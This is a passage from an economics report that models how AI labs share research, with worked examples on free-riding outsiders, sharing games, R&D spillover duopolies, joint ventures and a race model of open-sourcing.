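g = √(aκβ(n − 1))

With a = 1, κ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, capability grows in the long run by 7.1% a period with two sharers and 10% with three. In continuous time, it doubles in about 9.8 periods with two and 6.9 with three. If the labs move in whole periods, as in the two equations, doubling takes 10.1 and 7.3. A single sharer has nobody to learn from, so it never gets beyond its steady gain of a. Each further sharer adds less to the growth rate than the one before, because of the square root, but with seven sharers capability would still double in 4.0 periods in continuous time.

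In Young's version, sharing made labs a fixed 10% faster. Here the effect reinforces itself, because a more capable lab discloses more, which helps the others improve faster. The exact rates mean little, since nobody has measured κ or β in these units.

The calculation also holds each lab's own effort *a* fixed, though effort may change. Cohen and Levinthal give a reason for it to rise. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead.

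### The free-rider that overtakes

In this example, the three labs from before are at 10 (A), 8 (B) and 5 (C). A and B share in every period, and C stays closed but can read everything they share.

| Period | A (shares) | B (shares) | C (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| 15 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| 20 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 56.6 |

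C passes B in period 11 and A in period 13, although it started at half of A's capability and does no more research of its own than they do. A and B learn only from each other, while C learns from both. If nobody had shared, A, B and C would have had capabilities of 30, 28 and 25 in period 20.

More generally, an outsider that absorbs everything learns from n sharers, while each sharer learns from the n − 1 others. The outsider's stock is therefore n/(n − 1) times a sharer's, and its capability approaches the same ratio in the long run. The ratio is 2 with two sharers and 1.5 with three. The gap opens slowly, with C 1.26 times as capable as the average sharer in period 20 and 1.7 times in period 40.

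Letting labs learn from their own past work as well would not make up for the sharers' missing source, because C would learn from its own work too. If every lab's own capability feeds its private stock at the same rate β, the long-run ratio is still n/(n − 1). The change does affect A's lead over B. In the table, that lead shrinks from 2 to 0.3 over twenty periods because A has the weaker partner to learn from, but it would stay at 2 if both sharers also learned from their own work.

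An outsider falls behind the sharers only if it can use less of the available knowledge than they can. If its absorption is θ and the sharers absorb everything, its long-run capability is θn/(n − 1) times theirs, so it falls behind when θ is below (n − 1)/n. This threshold is one half with two sharers, two thirds with three and six sevenths with seven. With many sharers, the outsider's one extra source gives it only a small advantage, and even modest difficulty in using the others' work cancels it. If the sharers also absorb imperfectly, the result depends on the outsider's absorption relative to theirs.

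Which side of the threshold an outsider falls on probably depends on what the labs disclose. Anyone with enough hardware can run open weights, so there is little reason to expect an outsider to absorb less from them than a member does. Know-how about failed training runs, however, travels mostly through conversation, and labs that share with one another presumably talk more. Cohen and Levinthal's argument also implies that the dangerous free-rider for the sharers is a strong closed lab with a large research programme of its own, since a small newcomer could read the same papers and get much less out of them.

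### A sharing game for n labs

The overtaking result suggests that labs would rather not share, and a simpler game shows the incentive more clearly. Suppose n labs each choose in every period whether to share. Each lab that shares adds x to the capability of every other lab, including labs that don't share, and adds nothing to its own. With three labs, x = 1, λ = 1 and ξ = 0.2, a lab's payoff from one period is as follows.

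| How many of the other two share | Lab stays closed | Lab shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.4 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Sharing lowers the lab's payoff by 0.4 in every row, because it makes two rivals more capable by 1 each and the lab loses 0.2 for each unit. In general the loss is ξ(n − 1)x. Staying closed is the dominant choice, yet each of the three labs would get 1.2 if they all shared and gets nothing if none do. This is the prisoner's dilemma missing from Young's equations, and it appears as soon as a disclosure makes rivals more capable. Jones and Christopher Tonetti found a similar motive in a model of data, which is also non-rival. As Jones summarises it, firms that fear being displaced by competitors may hoard data that others could also have used.

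Mutual sharing does not always leave labs better off, though. If all n labs share, each gains (n − 1)x, and so does each of its n − 1 rivals. The net payoff is (n − 1)x(λ − (n − 1)ξ), which is positive only if λ exceeds (n − 1)ξ. With λ = 1 and ξ = 0.2, three, four or five labs all gain by sharing. With six, the benefit of each lab's own progress is cancelled by the harm from its rivals' progress. With seven, they are all worse off than if none had shared.

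If the labs meet repeatedly, a trigger strategy can sustain sharing. A lab that defects while the others still share collects (n − 1)x(λ − (n − 2)ξ) once, because its rivals each learn from one lab fewer, and gets nothing from the pool afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if:

δ ≥ ξ/(λ − (n − 2)ξ)

In the example, the threshold is 0.25 for three labs, 0.33 for four and 0.5 for five. With six it reaches 1, which no lab is patient enough to meet. These thresholds don't change if capability gained in one period lasts for ever, since that multiplies the values of cooperating and defecting by the same factor.

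Adding labs therefore makes a common stock grow faster but also makes it harder to keep the labs contributing. If the rivalry cost were lower, larger groups could gain from sharing, up to twenty labs with ξ = 0.05. But the rivalry cost is likely to be high when labs believe they are in a race.

Slow detection also raises the threshold, because a defector in the sharing game gains at once but is punished only after the others notice. If they took three periods to notice, three labs would need a δ of 0.63 and five would need 0.79. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the reward for defecting is delayed too, because a firm's internal capabilities bring profits only after the same lag that hides them from rivals.

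A members-only pool prevents free-riding, but it can trap labs in an arrangement that leaves them all worse off. If the other n − 1 labs already share among themselves, an outsider gets nothing while each rival gains (n − 2)x. The outsider therefore does better by joining whenever λ exceeds ξ, which is a much weaker condition than the one for mutual gain. With seven labs in the example, each member is 1.2x worse off than it would be with no pool, but a member that left would be 6x worse off than with no pool, so all seven stay.

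When research compounds, a lab that shares also gains from it later, because more capable rivals have more to disclose. The game leaves out this effect. If C had shared from the start in the three-lab example, its capability in period 20 would be 58.8 instead of 56.6, but its payoff would be lower, at 35.0 instead of 38.7, because A and B would be at 59.7 and 59.3 instead of about 45. Three sharers grow faster than two, however, and from period 37 onwards C's payoff would be higher if it had shared, even if A and B never punished it for staying closed. Counting all future periods, C does better by sharing if its δ is above about 0.86.

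This result gives some reason to hope that patient labs will share without being forced to. But it depends on growth compounding for decades at an unchanged rate, so it isn't relevant to a lab that expects the race to end within ten or twenty periods.

### What counts as a contribution

Young's rule for adding to the stock counts old knowledge again in every period. This did little harm when the stock affected only payoffs, but when the stock speeds up research, most of the growth comes from this repeated counting.

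Romer measures the stock by counting each design once. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026), which models people and AI agents exploring a subject together, similarly adds a result to the shared stock only if it is reusable and not already there. Griliches made the related point that research spending overstates what society learns. A firm may need to invest 50% more than its predecessor to make a product that is only 10% better, and may think this worthwhile because it can capture most of the older firm's profits. Measured by output, the stock of knowledge has then risen by 10%, not 50%.

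In the race model, the correction to Young's rule, which counts only a sharer's improvements after its first disclosure, follows the same principle. The stock that each sharer sees is then β(n − 1)T, and the long-run growth rate becomes aκβ(n − 1), without the square root. The square root made a very large difference because the numbers are so small. Alternatively, only the best disclosed capability might count, in which case the stock would be β times the capability of the strongest sharer among the other labs.

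| What enters the stock | Growth with two sharers | Growth with three sharers | Outsider that absorbs everything, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sharer's whole capability, every period | 7.1% | 10% | Ahead, by a factor of n/(n − 1) |
| Only new discoveries | 0.5% | 1.0% | Ahead, by a factor of n/(n − 1) |
| Only the best disclosed capability | 0.5% | 0.5% | Level with the sharers |

If only new discoveries count, the effect also starts very slowly. Two sharers that begin at 10 reach about 47 after twenty periods under Young's rule, 32 if only new discoveries count, and 30 if they never share. In this model, the claim that sharing greatly accelerates a race therefore depends largely on counting old knowledge again.

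The rule about the best disclosed capability removes the outsider's advantage because the sharers' knowledge is no longer added together. C overtook A and B by combining what they knew, which works only if A and B knew different things. Labs in the same field often make the same discoveries independently. If A's and B's discoveries overlapped completely, C would learn no more from both than each learns from the other.

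A stronger assumption is that a lab learns nothing from a rival that is behind it. Disclosure then helps followers catch up but does not speed up the leader, and an outsider that relies on reading alone can draw level but never get ahead. This seems a reasonable description of open weights, since downloading a model gives a lab only that model's capability. Papers and know-how from different labs are more likely to add up. So an outsider that gets only the sharers' weights will probably follow them closely, while one that also gets their ideas could pass them.

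### Knowledge that goes stale and ideas that get harder to find

Griliches distinguished two ways in which knowledge loses value. A firm's knowledge loses value to that firm when it leaks to competitors, though society still has it. He thought little of a firm's knowledge would remain private after ten years. Knowledge loses value to society when something better replaces it, and he expected this to happen more slowly, though he had almost no evidence on the rate. The shared stock of AI knowledge probably becomes obsolete faster than knowledge in most of the industries he had in mind. The curiosity framework also includes this kind of decay.

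If the stock loses 10% of its value each period, growth under Young's rule falls from 7.1% to 3.7% for two sharers and from 10% to 6.2% for three. Doubling then takes about 18.9 periods for two sharers and 11.2 for three. The outsider's long-run advantage stays the same, because its stock and the sharers' stocks decay at the same rate.

When only new discoveries count, decay matters more. Compounding then requires aκβ(n − 1) to exceed the rate of decay, but its value is 0.005 for two sharers and 0.01 for three, far below the decay rate of 0.1. The stock settles at a level where new disclosures just replace stale ones. Two sharers improve by a steady 5% more per period than they would alone, and three by 11% more. An outsider that absorbs everything ends up only about 5% ahead of the sharers. Under these assumptions, sharing again has a small, constant effect on speed in the race model, close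 to what Young assumed, though free-riding is still an advantage.

Diminishing returns weaken the growth result in a different way. Suppose the stock enters a lab's research as K^η, with η below 1 as in the amended version of Romer's equation, and Young's feeding rule again applies without decay. With η = 0.5, capability eventually grows as the cube of time. It still accelerates, but each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the one before. The outsider's advantage with two sharers shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.41. The outsider still falls behind if its absorption is below one half, because that threshold depends only on whose stock is larger.

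Growing research effort can restore steady growth. If every lab's a rises by 5% a period, perhaps because it hires more people or buys more chips, capability grows by 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 10% a period in the long run. The number of sharers affects the level of capability but not this growth rate, which is the counterpart of Jones's result about the size of the research workforce. With η = 0.5, three sharers are twice as capable at any given date as two would have been, which puts them about seven periods ahead. Sharing would make every milestone arrive earlier but would not shorten the time between milestones.

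It is harder to say how fast effort can grow. AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, and sharing papers does not add computing power. Jones has argued, with Philippe Aghion and Ben Jones, that what is essential but hard to improve may limit growth more than what people are good at. He has also raised the possibility that machines will replace some researchers. Each lab's effort, a, would then rise with its capability, so disclosures that made a lab more capable would also increase its effort. This could restore much of the compounding lost to diminishing returns.

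## Rival firms whose research leaks, and firms left out of joint research

In the sharing game for n labs, the modeller chose the rivalry cost, and each lab put the same effort into research whatever the others disclosed. In economists' models of competing firms, the market determines both the rivalry cost and the research effort. A firm does research to lower its costs, but some of what it learns leaks to its rivals, which lowers their costs and reduces its profit.

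### Two firms and a leak

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). They studied what happens when companies cooperate on research but still compete for customers, as in ESPRIT, the European research programme in information technology.

Two firms sell the same product. If they sell Q units in total, the price is a − bQ. Making one unit costs firm i:

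c − x_i − h·x_j

x_i is firm i's own research, measured by the cost it saves, and x_j is its rival's. The leakage h is the share of the rival's results that firm i gets for free. Research costs g·x_i²/2, so each further saving costs more than the one before. The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to sell.

One solves the model backwards. Once both firms know their costs, each sells the quantity that is its best reply to the other's, which for firm i is:

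q_i = [(a − c) + (2 − h)·x_i + (2h − 1)·x_j] / 3b

Its profit is b·q_i² − g·x_i²/2. A firm acting alone does research until a little more would add as much to its costs as to its earnings, which happens when 2(2 − h)·q_i/3 = g·x_i. Since the firms are identical, both do the same amount x, and q_i becomes [(a − c) + (1 + h)x]/3b. Substituting gives the research of each firm acting alone:

x = (a − c)(2 − h) / [4.5bg − (2 − h)(1 + h)]

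If the firms set their research jointly, they count its effect on both firms' sales, which is (2 − h) + (2h − 1) = 1 + h. Replacing 2 − h with 1 + h in the same steps gives:

x = (a − c)(1 + h) / [4.5bg − (1 + h)²]

Both formulas match the paper's, apart from the letters used. The next table uses the illustrative values a − c = 10, b = 1 and g = 2, and the figures derived from them are this report's own calculations. A firm's cost saving equals its own research plus the research that leaks in from its rival.

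| Leakage h | Research per firm, acting alone | Research per firm, set jointly | Cost saving, acting alone | Cost saving, set jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 2.86 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.57 | 1.68 | 3.21 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.75 | 1.83 | 2.95 | 3.21 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 8.00 |

The joint figures assume that the firms split the research equally. The original cost c must be at least 8, or the largest saving would push the unit cost below zero.

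### Why one half is the turning point

When firm 1 does one more unit of research, its own cost falls by 1. It sells more, which pushes the price down and reduces firm 2's sales. But the research also lowers firm 2's cost by h. A firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so firm 2's sales change in proportion to 2h − 1.

If h is below one half, firm 1's research harms firm 2 on balance, and firms acting alone do more research than is best for them jointly. If h is above one half, the research helps firm 2, but firm 1 pays the whole cost and ignores its rival's gain, so it does too little. The threshold is one half for any number of identical firms (own calculation).

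"Too little" here means too little to maximise the firms' joint profit. Customers also gain from cheaper products, so d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also calculate the amount of research that would be best for customers and firms together. In the example, it is 3.33 per firm without leakage and 8.57 when leakage is one half, which is more than the firms do under either arrangement. The 1988 paper ranked the arrangements wrongly for small leakage, and an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, corrected this. Firms acting alone come closest to the best amount when h is 0.4 or less, and are furthest from it when h is above one half. This standard includes only prices, profits and research costs, so it leaves out any harm from faster progress itself.

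### Leakage and the speed of research

Leakage alone hardly speeds up progress in this model. When firms act alone, each firm's cost saving rises from 2.86 without leakage to 3.33 when half of the research leaks, then falls back to 2.86 when all of it leaks. With full leakage, each firm does half as much research as it would without leakage and gets the other half from its rival. With N firms and full leakage, each would do 1/N as much (own calculation).

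In the market model, firms put in less effort as more of the benefit goes to competitors, whereas the race model with a growing stock holds effort fixed. The market model leaves out Cohen and Levinthal's reason for effort to rise, which is that a firm's own research helps it use what leaks from others. A firm there receives the leaked share however little research it does.

Rival firms may also both do research when both would earn more if neither did. Without leakage, each firm in the example earns 10.2 after paying for its research, while each would earn 11.1 if neither did any. But a firm that did research while its rival did none would earn 20.0 and leave the rival with 4.0, so both do it. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2021), in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, credit Bacchiega and co-authors with pointing out this prisoner's dilemma and showing that enough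 leakage removes it. In the example, it disappears once h exceeds about 0.08. Buccella and colleagues object that a firm deciding by itself would rather keep its results secret, so firms can't be expected to let enough leak. They find that the dilemma also disappears, without any leakage, if the firms' products differ enough.

### When firms choose what to disclose

So far, the firms have had no control over h. *A note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1999) lets them choose it. The firms disclose nothing when they set their research separately and share everything when they set it jointly.

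In later work, the first of these results depends on timing. Buccella and colleagues report that firms generally choose secrecy in models where they decide whether to share their research after doing it. In models where they decide beforehand, they often choose to share, depending on factors such as whether they compete on price or quantity, where they locate, and how strong the leakage is.

For this example, the table shows one firm's profit under the two timings, assuming each firm discloses either everything or nothing. In the "after" row, each firm has already done 2.86 units of research, the amount it would choose if it expected secrecy. In the "before" row, each firm commits to a disclosure policy, then chooses its research knowing both policies.

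| When the firms decide | Neither discloses | Both disclose | Only the rival discloses | Only this firm discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After research | 10.2 | 19.3 | 30.2 | 2.9 |
| Before research | 10.2 | 16.3 | 23.0 | 4.1 |

Whether the firms decide on disclosure early or late, each does better by staying closed, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both disclosed. This is the dilemma in von Hippel's table, derived here from prices and costs. Deciding early reduces the dilemma only slightly. A firm that alone commits to disclosure cuts its research to 0.71, while its closed rival, which can use that research and keep its own private, raises its research to 4.29.

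So disclosing early does not raise a firm's profit when the products are identical. To let them differ, one can write firm i's price as a − b(q_i + d·q_j), as Buccella and colleagues do. If d is 1 the products are identical, and if d is 0 customers don't see them as alternatives. With d = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, a firm that decides before research earns 39.6 if both disclose and 38.0 if it stays closed while its rival discloses. If its rival is closed, it earns 23.1 by staying closed too and 20.4 by disclosing. Each firm's best reply is now to do what its rival does, so the firms could end up in an equilibrium where both disclose or one where both stay closed. With these numbers, sharing is an equilibrium only if d is below about 0.39.

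Disclosure benefits a firm here because it makes the rival larger, a larger rival does more research, and that research leaks back to the firm. This benefit ends once the rival has finished its research. After that, a firm does best to disclose nothing if it sells any substitute for the rival's product (d above 0), and everything if it sells a complement (d below 0), because a cheaper complement raises demand for its own product.

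Product differences also move the turning point for research done alone from one half to d/2 (own calculation). Two labs whose models serve rather different customers would therefore do less research than would be best for them jointly, even at modest leakage.

Joint research does not guarantee full sharing either. *A further note on endogenous spillovers in a non-tournament R&D duopoly* (Tesoriere, 2008) gives an example in which cooperating firms do best with minimal leakage, or with one firm leaking more than the other. Secrecy can be more profitable when, for example, a = 8, c = 5, b = 1 and g = 0.1. If each firm saves 2.5 and they share everything, both can produce at no cost, and their total profit is 13.6. If one firm does all the research and keeps the result, its rival can't match its price and leaves the market, and the total profit is 14.8 (own calculation). The partners would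 then agree to keep only one firm in the market and divide the profit.

### Pooling results without pooling budgets

A research joint venture is an agreement among firms to share research results, and sometimes to set their research budgets together. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that when members share all their results but set their own budgets, technology improves less and prices are higher than when firms work independently. In their model, a venture that also sets budgets jointly gives the highest combined gain to customers and firms when the firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

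With full sharing, each firm's costs fall by 2.86 if the firms set their budgets separately and by 8.00 if they set them jointly (last row of the first table). In the example, a venture with separate budgets does worse than independent firms at any leakage between 0 and 1, and no better than firms that keep everything secret.

Young's consortium, which pools weights and checkpoints, looks more like the venture with separate budgets. If its members behaved like these firms, each would cut back its own research and wait for the others, and no audit of disclosures would detect it. Young's equations can't represent this free-riding because they hold each lab's own research constant.

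Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, extended the analysis to larger numbers of firms. When leakage is large enough, research falls short of a second-best benchmark, which is less demanding than the full social optimum, whether or not the firms set their research budgets jointly. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, describe circumstances in which splitting a single venture lowers prices, and in those circumstances exactly two competing ventures are best. Young's model is less favourable to rival blocs, because a split there only makes each pool smaller.

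### How much must leak before an outsider gains

Suppose all but one of N identical firms form a venture, and each member's unit cost falls by y. A share h leaks out, so the outsider's cost falls by h·y. In a market like the one above, each firm's sales rise by N/[(N + 1)b] for every unit by which its own cost falls, and drop by 1/[(N + 1)b] for every unit by which one rival's cost falls. The change in the outsider's sales is therefore:

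[N·h·y − (N − 1)·y] / [(N + 1)b]

This is positive only if h exceeds (N − 1)/N. The outsider needs more than half of the members' saving if there are two firms, two thirds if there are three, and six sevenths if there are seven. The threshold rises because each additional member pushes the price down, while the outsider's cost falls by h·y regardless of the number of members. The derivation is this report's own calculation, as is the following example, which has three firms, a − c = 10, b = 1 and y = 3. Profits are before the cost of research.

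| Case | Outsider's profit | Each member's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No venture | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Venture, nothing leaks | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| Venture, half leaks | 4.52 | 13.14 |
| Venture, two thirds leaks | 6.25 | 12.25 |
| Venture, everything leaks | 10.56 | 10.56 |

An outsider can thus receive, for free, half of what the members learn and still lose more than a quarter of its profit. If nothing leaks and the members cut their costs by 5 instead of 3, the outsider can't sell anything.

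If several firms stay out and each receives the same share, the threshold is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of members. Other outsiders don't raise it, because their costs fall by no more than any one outsider's own. When members do more research, outsiders below the threshold do less and their market shrinks, while outsiders above it do more. Poyago-Theotoky found the same threshold of k/(k + 1) while studying research incentives, according to *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008), a review for a project on sharing Earth observation data.

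This threshold resembles the absorption threshold in the race model with a growing stock, which determines whether an outsider falls behind the sharers. In the market model, an outsider has higher costs than the members whenever leakage is below 1, and the threshold instead determines whether the outsider is still better off than if the members had never cooperated.

### Members who shut the door, and outsiders who stay away

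Below the threshold, outsiders want to join. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) shows that whether they can depends on who controls admission. In its model, each firm starts with one unit of a productive asset, such as know-how. A member of a venture of size k can use k units, an outsider can use only its own, and nothing leaks. If anyone may join, the only stable outcome is one venture containing the whole industry, which is also best for customers. If existing members must consent, they often refuse new members.

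Suppose there are five firms, each unit of the asset lowers a firm's cost by 1, and a − c = 20 with b = 1. Without a venture, each firm earns 12.25. If four firms form a venture, each earns 20.25 and the fifth earns 2.25. If they admit the fifth, all five earn 17.36 (own calculation from Yi's formula). The fifth firm's entry lowers the members' costs by 1 and its own by 4, so the members lose more to the stronger competitor than they gain from its asset. In this version of the model, the large venture generally includes about three quarters of the industry.

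The fifth firm would gain 15.1 by joining and the four members would lose 11.6 in total, so it could pay them enough to make up for their loss. In a smaller market, with a − c = 11.5, the five firms together earn slightly more if the fifth stays out, so no membership fee would suit both sides.

The result also depends on whether each extra unit of the shared asset is worth more or less than the one before. If each is worth much more, the whole industry ends up in one venture even when members control entry. If each is worth less, the industry divides. In one of Yi's examples with diminishing benefits, an industry of three to seven firms leaves exactly one outside, and an industry of eight to 36 splits into three groups, one of which is a single firm. Yi leaves out investment, but notes that letting latecomers enter freely might discourage early members from investing. The same problem arises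 in Young's model, and antitrust writers have suggested entry fees as a remedy.

When results leak freely, firms would rather stay out of joint research, as in Yi and Shin's *Endogenous formation of research coalitions with spillovers* (2000). Firms in each group agree on research budgets, but Heumesser points out that the paper assumes results leak to outsiders as much as they do among members. The model therefore has no members-only pool of knowledge. Members of a large group do more research because they count the benefit to one another, and everybody else benefits without paying. Firms in small groups, or on their own, earn more than firms in large ones.

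Suppose there are five firms with full leakage, a − c = 10, b = 1 and g = 2, and only one group can form. (The original cost c must now be at least 23.) If all five set research jointly, each earns 9.1. A firm that leaves while the other four continue earns 9.7. The remaining four earn 5.54 each, and a second firm would earn 5.60 by leaving, so one does. The group settles at three members, who earn 4.3 each, while the two outsiders earn 5.6 each. Without any cooperation, each firm would earn 3.6 (own calculation).

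A working paper by one of the two authors, Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, reports that a group containing the whole industry is rarely stable when leakage is high, whoever controls admission. Exclusive membership still produces larger groups and more research than open membership, the opposite of the result for ventures that leak nothing. When research leaks, the right to refuse entry probably helps because a firm that leaves can't count on joining another group.

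Most real arrangements lie between these extremes, with full sharing inside the venture and partial leakage outside it. Poyago-Theotoky (1995) studied this case in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly* and found that the best venture contains every firm, but the one that forms is usually smaller. Heumesser explains that members stop admitting firms once a newcomer would lower their profit.

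### From a market to a race

Much of this applies to AI developers. The models are about production costs, but making an AI system worth one unit more to every customer changes sales in the same way as making it one unit cheaper to run. The market models also imply that the rivalry cost ξ is λ/N, where λ is the value of a unit of the firm's own capability, because a firm's own improvement affects its sales N times as strongly as one rival's improvement does (own calculation).

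In the n-lab sharing game, all labs gain from universal sharing only if λ exceeds (n − 1)ξ. This always holds when ξ = λ/n, so labs that compete only for customers would all be better off if everyone shared, however many labs there were. The case in which seven labs share and all end up worse off arises only if being behind harms a lab beyond lost sales, as it might for a state that fears a rival's weapons.

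Whatever the rivalry cost, the outsider gains if h exceeds (N − 1)ξ/λ. With ξ at 0.2 and λ at 1, the threshold is 0.4 for three labs and 0.8 for five. For seven it is 1.2, so even complete leakage would leave the outsider worse off than if the others had never cooperated.

In the sharing game, as in Yi's, existing members may refuse to admit another firm. With the same values, two labs that already share would gain by admitting a third, three would be indifferent about a fourth, and four would refuse a fifth (own calculation). Proposals for a consortium of AI developers tend to focus on labs that won't join, but when the rivalry cost is high, the leading labs might object to admitting others.

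The leakage rate probably varies a great deal across AI research. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that generic research leaks more than work on a specific application, and that results are easier to use when products are standardized. Sharing is complete only under arrangements such as a common laboratory. By that reasoning, general training methods should leak more than the details of a particular product. Leakage may also change what firms study. Bae describes a line of models, beginning with Kamien and Zang, in which firms whose research leaks may choose narrow approaches useful mainly to themselves.

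In the market models, firms do research once and sell once. They have no shared stock of knowledge that grows, and doing research doesn't make later research easier. Rivals can't punish a firm in a later round for its secrecy, and an outsider can at best catch up with the members, whereas in the race model with a growing stock it could overtake them.

Adding a stock of knowledge would also change the outsider's threshold. In AI, outsiders often learn nearly everything, but some months later. Suppose each member's savings grow by y every period and all of it reaches the outsider after L periods. After t periods the members have saved t·y and the outsider (t − L)·y, so the effective leakage is 1 − L/t, which starts at zero and approaches 1. It passes the threshold of (N − 1)/N when t = N·L. With a delay of two periods, the outsider would be worse off for the first six periods in an industry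 of three firms, and for the first fourteen in an industry of seven (own calculation). After that, if it was still in business, it would gain from the venture that excluded it.

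## Followers open, leaders closed: a winner-takes-all model of open source

In the market models, an outsider is usually a firm that the others won't admit, or one that hopes to free-ride on their research. In AI, the closed developer is often the leader, and nobody has excluded it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each lab decides whether to open its model to everyone. They ask when opening is in a lab's interest, not whether labs ought to do it.

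### Position and lead

Each lab i ends up at a position P_i, which measures its scientific progress and plays the part of capability T in the earlier models. In changed letters:

P_i = d_i + e_i·s_i + Σ f_ji·s_j

The baseline d_i is how far lab i would get through its own research alone. The community gain e_i is what it gets from people outside the race if it opens its model. They may fix bugs or extend the model, and a reputation for openness may help the lab hire. The last term sums what lab i gains from each rival j that opens. Unlike Young's bonus γ, the community gain has a clear source and can differ between labs.

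A lab's payoff is its lead over its best rival:

U_i = P_i − (position of the best-placed rival)

So a unit of the lab's own capability is worth 1, and the rivalry cost is 1 for the best rival and 0 for all the others.

Mladenovic and colleagues describe this as a winner-takes-all race, but each lab's payoff depends on how far ahead or behind it is. A leader that is 5 ahead gets half as much as one that is 10 ahead, and a lab in third place gains by narrowing the gap even if it never wins. If only the winner got anything, and everyone knew who it would be, most labs would not care whether they were open or closed. The payoff makes more sense as a stand-in for a lab's chance of winning, which presumably grows with its lead.

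### Three labs

Suppose A, B and C have baselines of 100, 90 and 60, and each gains 6 from the community if it opens. If A opens, B gains 9 and C gains 20. If B opens, A gains 3 and C gains 12. If C opens, A gains 2 and B gains 4. These numbers are illustrative, and all results from them are this report's own calculations.

| Labs that open | A | B | C | A's lead over B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
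| None | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 250 |
| C | 102 | 94 | 66 | 8 | 262 |
| B | 103 | 96 | 72 | 7 | 271 |
| B and C | 105 | 100 | 78 | 5 | 283 |
| A | 106 | 99 | 80 | 7 | 285 |
| A and C | 108 | 103 | 86 | 5 | 297 |
| A and B | 109 | 105 | 92 | 4 | 306 |
| All | 111 | 109 | 98 | 2 | 318 |

If A opens, it moves up by 6 but B moves up by 9, so A's lead shrinks by 3 whatever the other two do. If B opens, it moves up by 6 and A by only 3. If C opens, it moves up by 6 and A by only 2. Staying closed is therefore A's dominant choice, and opening is dominant for B and C. The only equilibrium is the row in which B and C open and A stays closed.

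### When opening pays

Mladenovic and colleagues state the general condition as a lemma. When lab i opens, its own position rises by e_i, its gain from the community. Its best rival's position may also rise, and the lab's payoff changes by the difference between the two rises. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if every open lab gains at least as much from the community as its openness adds to its best rival's position, and no closed lab would gain more by opening than it would add to its best rival's position.

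The leader's best rival may not be the same lab before and after labs share their work. Suppose C started at 85 instead of 60. With B and C open and A closed, A, B and C would reach 105, 100 and 103, so A would lead C by 2. If A opened as well, C would reach 123 and lead A by 12. A lab that learns quickly and starts close behind gives the leader much more reason to stay closed than the runner-up does.

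Because the best rival can change, the exact condition is sensitive to every number in the model, so Mladenovic and colleagues offer a cruder test that they consider more robust. A lab opens if it would gain more from the community than any rival would gain from its model, and stays closed if every rival would gain more than it would. The printed formula swaps the two indices, so it compares the community gain with what the lab would gain from its rivals' models. That version would have A open and C stay closed. With the indices corrected, the test gives the right answer for A and C but none for B, because C would gain 12 from B's model, more than the community gain of 6. C's gain doesn't affect B's choice, because C is too far behind to be B's best rival.

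Mladenovic and colleagues also expect that if every lab were closed, a trailing lab would open first, because the leaders would learn little from its model while the community might still help it a good deal. In the example, C would gain 4 by opening first and B would gain 3, while A would lose 3.

This conclusion depends on an assumption about the gains. A lab's own baseline does not appear in the condition, so being behind matters only if the lab also has little to teach the leader. That assumption seems reasonable, but one could as easily assume that outside developers prefer to work on the best model available. If each lab's community gain were 10% of its baseline, A would get 10 by opening, more than the 9 it gives B, and all three labs would open. So the case for closed leaders holds only if, as a model improves, the community's help grows more slowly than the model's value to rivals.

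Policy can change the community gain. Mladenovic and colleagues point to the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, which save compliance costs that a lab could spend on research. Suppose the exemption were worth 2 units of progress to any lab that opened. A would stay closed, since opening would yield 8 and staying closed 9. B and C, which would have opened anyway, would collect the 2 units, and A's lead would fall to 3. If the exemption were worth 4, A would open too. Mladenovic and colleagues make a similar complaint, that the rules do not depend on where a lab stands in the race.

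### The closed leader's shrinking lead

A free-rides in the equilibrium, gaining 5 from the models that B and C release, so it ends up more capable than if everyone had stayed closed. But its lead over B falls from 10 to 5, because B gains 6 from the community and 4 from C. A would prefer that nobody opened, even though it would then lose its gain of 5.

In the race model with a growing stock, a closed lab could overtake the sharers because it learned from all of them, while each sharer had one fewer source. Here a sharer also learns from the community, so it has the advantage whenever it gains more from the community than the closed lab gains from reading its model. B gains 6 from the community, and A gains 3 from B. If B gained 12 from the community, it would finish at 106 and overtake A, which finishes at 105. Even then A would not open, because opening would leave it 4 behind instead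 of 1.

The model adds up what a lab learns from different rivals. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that these gains are independent, so that they don't need a separate number for every combination of open labs, and they mention relaxing the assumption as future work. The example comes out differently if rivals' models overlap and a lab gains only from the most useful one, much as under the feeding rule in which only the best disclosure counts. With B and C open, A would then lead B by 3. If A opened too, B would gain 9 from A's model but lose the separate 4 from C's, a net gain of 5, while the community would add 6 to A's position. A would therefore open, and the leader would no longer be closed in equilibrium.

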